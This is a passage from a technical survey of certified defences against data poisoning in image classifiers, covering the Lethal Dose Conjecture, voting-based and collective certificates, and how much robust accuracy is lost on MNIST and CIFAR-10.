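MIBP-Cert and the exact method answer the criticism that the bounds loosen during training, but only for models far smaller than those in the barrier experiments. None of these papers has yet achieved their precision on even a modest image classifier. For changed images, the step-by-step methods have no certificate on all ten MNIST digits or on CIFAR-10, where voting defences have worst-case guarantees.

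For now, the most realistic use is fine-tuning. A developer with a trusted network and a new, less trusted dataset can update only the last layers, in a few large batches. This exposes few parameters to possible poisoning, and the intervals grow little over so few updates. The certificate still assumes that the original network is clean, and it is useful only if the guaranteed accuracy after fine-tuning is higher than the network's accuracy before.

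## How much of the loss is unavoidable?

Every worst-case guarantee so far comes with lower accuracy or a limit on the size of the attacks it covers. Some of this loss is unavoidable for any defence that learns from data an attacker may have changed. The rest comes from weak networks and overly conservative proofs, so researchers may be able to recover it.

### Three meanings of "tight"

Researchers often call a certificate tight, but they use the word in three ways.

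The bagging radius of Jia and colleagues is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from the vote shares alone.

A certificate is exact if it equals the true worst case. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call a certificate exact if it finds the largest number of changed labels a prediction can withstand, rather than a lower bound on that number.

Finally, a certificate may be close to the damage that known attacks cause. This is good evidence if the certificate covers the worst case, as Steinhardt and colleagues' upper bound on the error does, but not if it covers only sampled attacks. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) also computes both upper and lower bounds.

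Attack results can also be misleading. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) warns that averaging success rates over random test images hides how vulnerable the easiest targets are.

| Certifier | Sense in which it is tight |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over separate parts or random samples | best possible if only the votes are known |
| Noise on small samples (Rose and Oprea) | nearly the best possible from the vote shares, with some slack from averaging over samples |
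| Interval bounds on training | none |
| Mixed-integer certification of the whole of training | exact for one linear layer, if the solver finishes |
| Kernel certificates for changed labels | exact for infinitely wide networks |
| Barrier method | close to the attacks it sampled |

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Even an exact certificate describes only one defence, and a different defence might withstand far more poisoning of the same data. Wang, Levine and Feizi, who developed voting over separate and overlapping parts of the training data, proposed a limit for all defences in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022).

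Suppose even the most efficient learner needs at least n clean examples before it is likely to classify a particular test image correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than N/n insertions and removals, up to a constant factor. Beyond that point, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the learner no more likely to be right than a random guess. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their training data, such as one that always answers "truck".

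For example, if N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, the limit is on the order of 50 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the training set. A random sample of 1,000 examples would then contain one poisoned example on average, and none only 37% of the time. A learner that needs 1,000 examples will therefore usually get some poison. This is only an intuition, because a learner that sees all 50,000 examples might dilute or detect the poison. The conjecture is that no such method helps by more than a constant factor.

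A developer could split the same data into 50 parts of 1,000. If 40 networks vote for the right label and 10 for the runner-up, the lead is 30 and the vote tolerates 15 changes. This is the same order of magnitude as 50, but the unknown constant matters a lot in practice because the true limit could be 20 or 500.

As with voting, a larger training set raises the number of tolerable poisons but not their share. The share depends only on n, which varies between images. Wang and colleagues note that a handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9. An image that takes only 100 examples to learn would have a limit of about 500 poisons.

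### What is proved

Wang and colleagues offer proofs for three simplified tasks:

- The images are already sorted perfectly into k groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k examples. An attacker can swap the labels of the test image's group with those of a randomly chosen group. This affects at most about 2/k of the data and leaves the learner guessing.
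- There are m unrelated inputs, and the learner has to memorise a label for each. It needs on the order of m examples, and the attacker only has to change the copies of one input, about 1/m of the data.
- Each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points, and the right label is that of the nearest centre.

They also give a more general argument, which compares two possible worlds where the test image has different correct labels. If δ_TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of a single training example in the two worlds, a learner needs at least about 1/δ_TV examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing a share δ_TV of it on average. So when the worlds look alike, a learner needs many examples, and an attacker has to change only a small share of them.

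This argument has a gap because 1/δ_TV is only the minimum number of examples the learner needs, and in noisy tasks it may need about 1/δ_TV². Suppose that 55% of people call an ambiguous photograph "truck" and 45% call it "ship", and the training set consists of 50,000 of their labels. The majority among about 160 labels is "truck" 90% of the time, so N/n is about 310. But an attacker has to insert about 5,000 "ship" labels to overturn the majority among all 50,000. If the split is 50.5% to 49.5%, N/n falls to about 3, while the attacker still needs 500 insertions. The number of insertions needed is therefore not a fixed multiple of N/n, since it is about 16 times N/n in the first case and more than 160 times in the second.

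Read literally, the conjecture seems too pessimistic for very noisy tasks. The published result for Gaussian clouds appears to have the same gap when a test point is almost equally far from two centres, because it gives only a minimum for n. The problem is less serious for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where few labels are ambiguous. The example also isn't evidence against voting, because if each of 50,000 voters saw a single label, the vote would tolerate about 2,500 changes, half of what the attacker needs against a direct count.

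No general proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared since 2022. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) studies the related question of how low an error any learner with unlimited computation can guarantee when the attacker targets a known test example. One of its proofs uses a random subsample of the training data, much as bagging does. The subsample's size is roughly proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the poisoned fraction, so the average number of poisoned examples in it shrinks towards zero as ρ does.

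### Better learners, larger radii

If the conjecture is right, voting over separate parts is already within a constant factor of the limit, provided the base learner is as efficient as possible. Larger radii would then have to come from networks that learn from fewer images.

Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images (by rotating them or shifting their colours, for example) to give a network more variety. The new networks matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as many images on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as many on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The team could therefore split the data into more parts without making each network less accurate. At similar certified accuracy, the number of tolerated changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

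They credit the augmentation, but they also trained the new networks with smaller batches, a lower learning rate, and 600 or 1,000 passes over the data instead of 200. Some of the gain may come from these changes.

The experiment also doesn't test the central conjecture. Doubling the number of networks while keeping their accuracy the same doubles the lead, so the radius doubles whether or not the conjecture is true. Refuting the conjecture would require a defence that tolerates far more than N/n poisons.

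One apparent exception to the conjecture was a nearest-neighbour defence, which labels a test image by a vote among the most similar training images. On CIFAR-10 it tolerated many more poisons than voting among models trained on separate parts of the data, at least when a low clean accuracy was acceptable. If the conjecture holds, such a defence must contain a more efficient learner. Wang and colleagues extracted one that compares images by the directions of their edges and abstains if no training image is close enough. When they used it as the base learner, voting became about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence, so the defence's advantage came from a better learner rather than a better way of resisting poison.

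### Known attacks do much less damage

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, argue that the conjecture can exaggerate the threat to overall accuracy. They compare certificates with the strongest attacks known at the time:

| Dataset | Certified accuracy of a vote | Measured accuracy of a single network under attack |
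|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% with 0.5% poisoned (500 parts) | falls from 95% to 81% with 3% poisoned |
| MNIST | 0% with 1% poisoned (1,200 parts) | falls from over 99% to about 90% with 3% poisoned |

The zeros arise because 0.5% of CIFAR-10 is 250 images, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote of 500 networks if each image controls one network. The table also compares different models, and a stronger attack may exist. But Suya and colleagues think it unlikely that any attack could reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero by poisoning 0.5% of the data.

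They attribute the difference to the certificates' assumptions that the attacker can choose the worst set of poisons for each test image separately and can change existing images, whereas these attacks only insert new ones.

The damage also depends on the task. In their experiments with linear classifiers, inserting 3% poisoned examples raised the error by less than four percentage points for two pairs of MNIST digits, but by more than 30 points on a dataset of emails. A task is harder to poison when its classes are compact and far apart, and when the attacker has little freedom in choosing the poisons. To show the effect of that freedom, they let poisoned pixels range from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, and the added error on ones and sevens doubled from 2.2 to 4.4 points. The conjecture cannot explain this difference, because the clean data, and therefore n, had not changed.

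### Certifying many images together

The assumption that every test image faces its own worst attack is the easiest one to remove. Suppose three networks vote on three images, and each image gets two correct votes:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | right | right | wrong |
| Image 2 | wrong | right | right |
| Image 3 | right | wrong | right |

An attacker who controls one network can overturn any one of these predictions, so the certified accuracy is 0% if we check the images separately. But the attacker has to choose a network before the vote. Controlling A overturns the predictions for images 1 and 3, controlling B overturns those for 1 and 2, and controlling C overturns those for 2 and 3. One prediction always stays correct, so the guaranteed accuracy is 33%.

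A collective certificate makes this calculation for a whole set of test images. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) expresses it as an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each network the attacker might control. The solver looks for the choice that changes the most predictions within the attacker's budget. The result is the best possible if the certifier knows only the training samples and the votes.

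Solving the problem exactly can take too long, so the method divides the test images into batches, finds the worst attack on each batch and adds up the damage. The total is an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, because a real attacker has to use the same poisons against every batch.

With CIFAR-10 split into 50 separate parts and ten insertions or removals, checking test images individually certified an accuracy of 47.1%. A collective calculation over all 10,000 test images reached 48.5% before the solver ran out of time. Running the calculation in batches reached 51.1%.

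Chen and colleagues also found a loss caused by how the training images are distributed among the networks. If a developer draws 50 fixed samples at random, some images end up in several of them. An attacker who picks those images can alter the training data of more than half of the networks with only a few changes. With five changes allowed, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was zero with random samples and 61% with a fixed rule that sends each image to one part.

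### The mixed-integer method

*Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a student thesis by Ooi at Imperial College London, extends collective certificates to overlapping parts and run-offs. The solver sets how many poisons go in each part, and an image counts as lost when enough of its networks' votes have changed. Ooi points out that the original certificate for overlapping parts can count the same network twice when two poisoned pieces of data both reach it. The new method avoids this, so it can improve the result even for a single image.

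The next table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, or k = 50 where the parts overlap. It leaves out Ooi's results for overlapping parts with 20 changes because they come from only 100 images.

| Voting method | 10 changes, images separately | 10 changes, in batches | 20 changes, images separately | 20 changes, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, majority vote | 46.3% | 54.3% | 19.5% | 24.0% |
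| Separate parts, run-off | 49.0% | 56.2% | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Separate parts, 16 averaged networks each, run-off | 52.8% | 58.4% | 27.4% | 33.9% |
| Overlapping parts, majority vote | 48.2% | 52.9% | | |
| Overlapping parts, run-off | 50.7% | 55.6% | | |

Ooi reports that the method certifies up to 14% more test samples than per-sample counting, a rise from 19.5% to 33.9% with 20 changes. Eight of those 14 points come from averaging 16 networks per part and holding a run-off, so joint counting accounts for less than half of the rise. When the voting method is held fixed, joint counting adds at most eight points, which it does for the majority vote with ten changes.

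Larger batches help because the attacker has to spread the same poisons over more images. For the majority vote with ten changes, certified accuracy was 50.5% with batches of 100 and 54.3% with batches of 400. Even larger batches might raise it further, but the solver already had up to half an hour per batch. Overlapping parts involve many more networks, so Ooi could use batches of only 40 with ten changes. As a result, overlapping parts did worse than separate parts under joint counting, even though they do better when each image is certified alone.

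The unusually high figures that Rezaei and colleagues reported for 32 averaged networks per part, such as 61.5% for ten changes, are probably a mistake. In these experiments, Ooi certified images separately with the same number of networks and got 53.0% for ten changes and 27.6% for twenty, almost the same as with 16 networks.

Like any bound on overall accuracy, a joint count does not protect one particular image.

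### When one poison does not control a network

Both collective methods can still be loose if they assume that a single poisoned image controls a network's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this assumption for label changes by counting how many changed labels each network can withstand. They prove that these counts can be combined exactly by comparing the leading label with one rival at a time, because if a third label overtakes both, it was an easier target for the attacker. The calculation is fast because it doesn't have to check every possible outcome of the vote.

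Ooi combined joint counting with the interval bounds of Sosnin and colleagues and tested the method on an artificial dataset of two half circles. With five networks and up to 20 poisons, it certified predictions over 88% of the test space, compared with 79% when it treated test points separately. In another experiment, however, going from one network to ten reduced the certified share from 93% to 82%, because each network had fewer training examples, which made its interval bounds looser.

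### Where the accuracy goes

On CIFAR-10, replacing one network with a vote among 50 lowers accuracy by at least 20 percentage points, even without an attack. The individual networks are weak because each is trained on only 1,000 images. Better augmentation or a pretrained network that the developer trusts could recover part of the loss.

Allowing ten insertions or removals lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 70% to 46%, a further 24 points. Joint counting recovers eight of those points, so at least a third of this loss comes from loose counting. Averaging and run-offs recover another four. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 12 points a real attacker could remove, because no certifier has measured how many changed images each of these networks can withstand.

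Any loss that would remain with the best learners and exact counting is due to the threat model. If the conjecture is roughly right for CIFAR-10, and an image takes 1,000 examples to learn, no defence can protect that image against thousands of arbitrary insertions. A developer who needs protection on that scale has to restrict the attacker, for example by drawing most of the training data from a trusted source.
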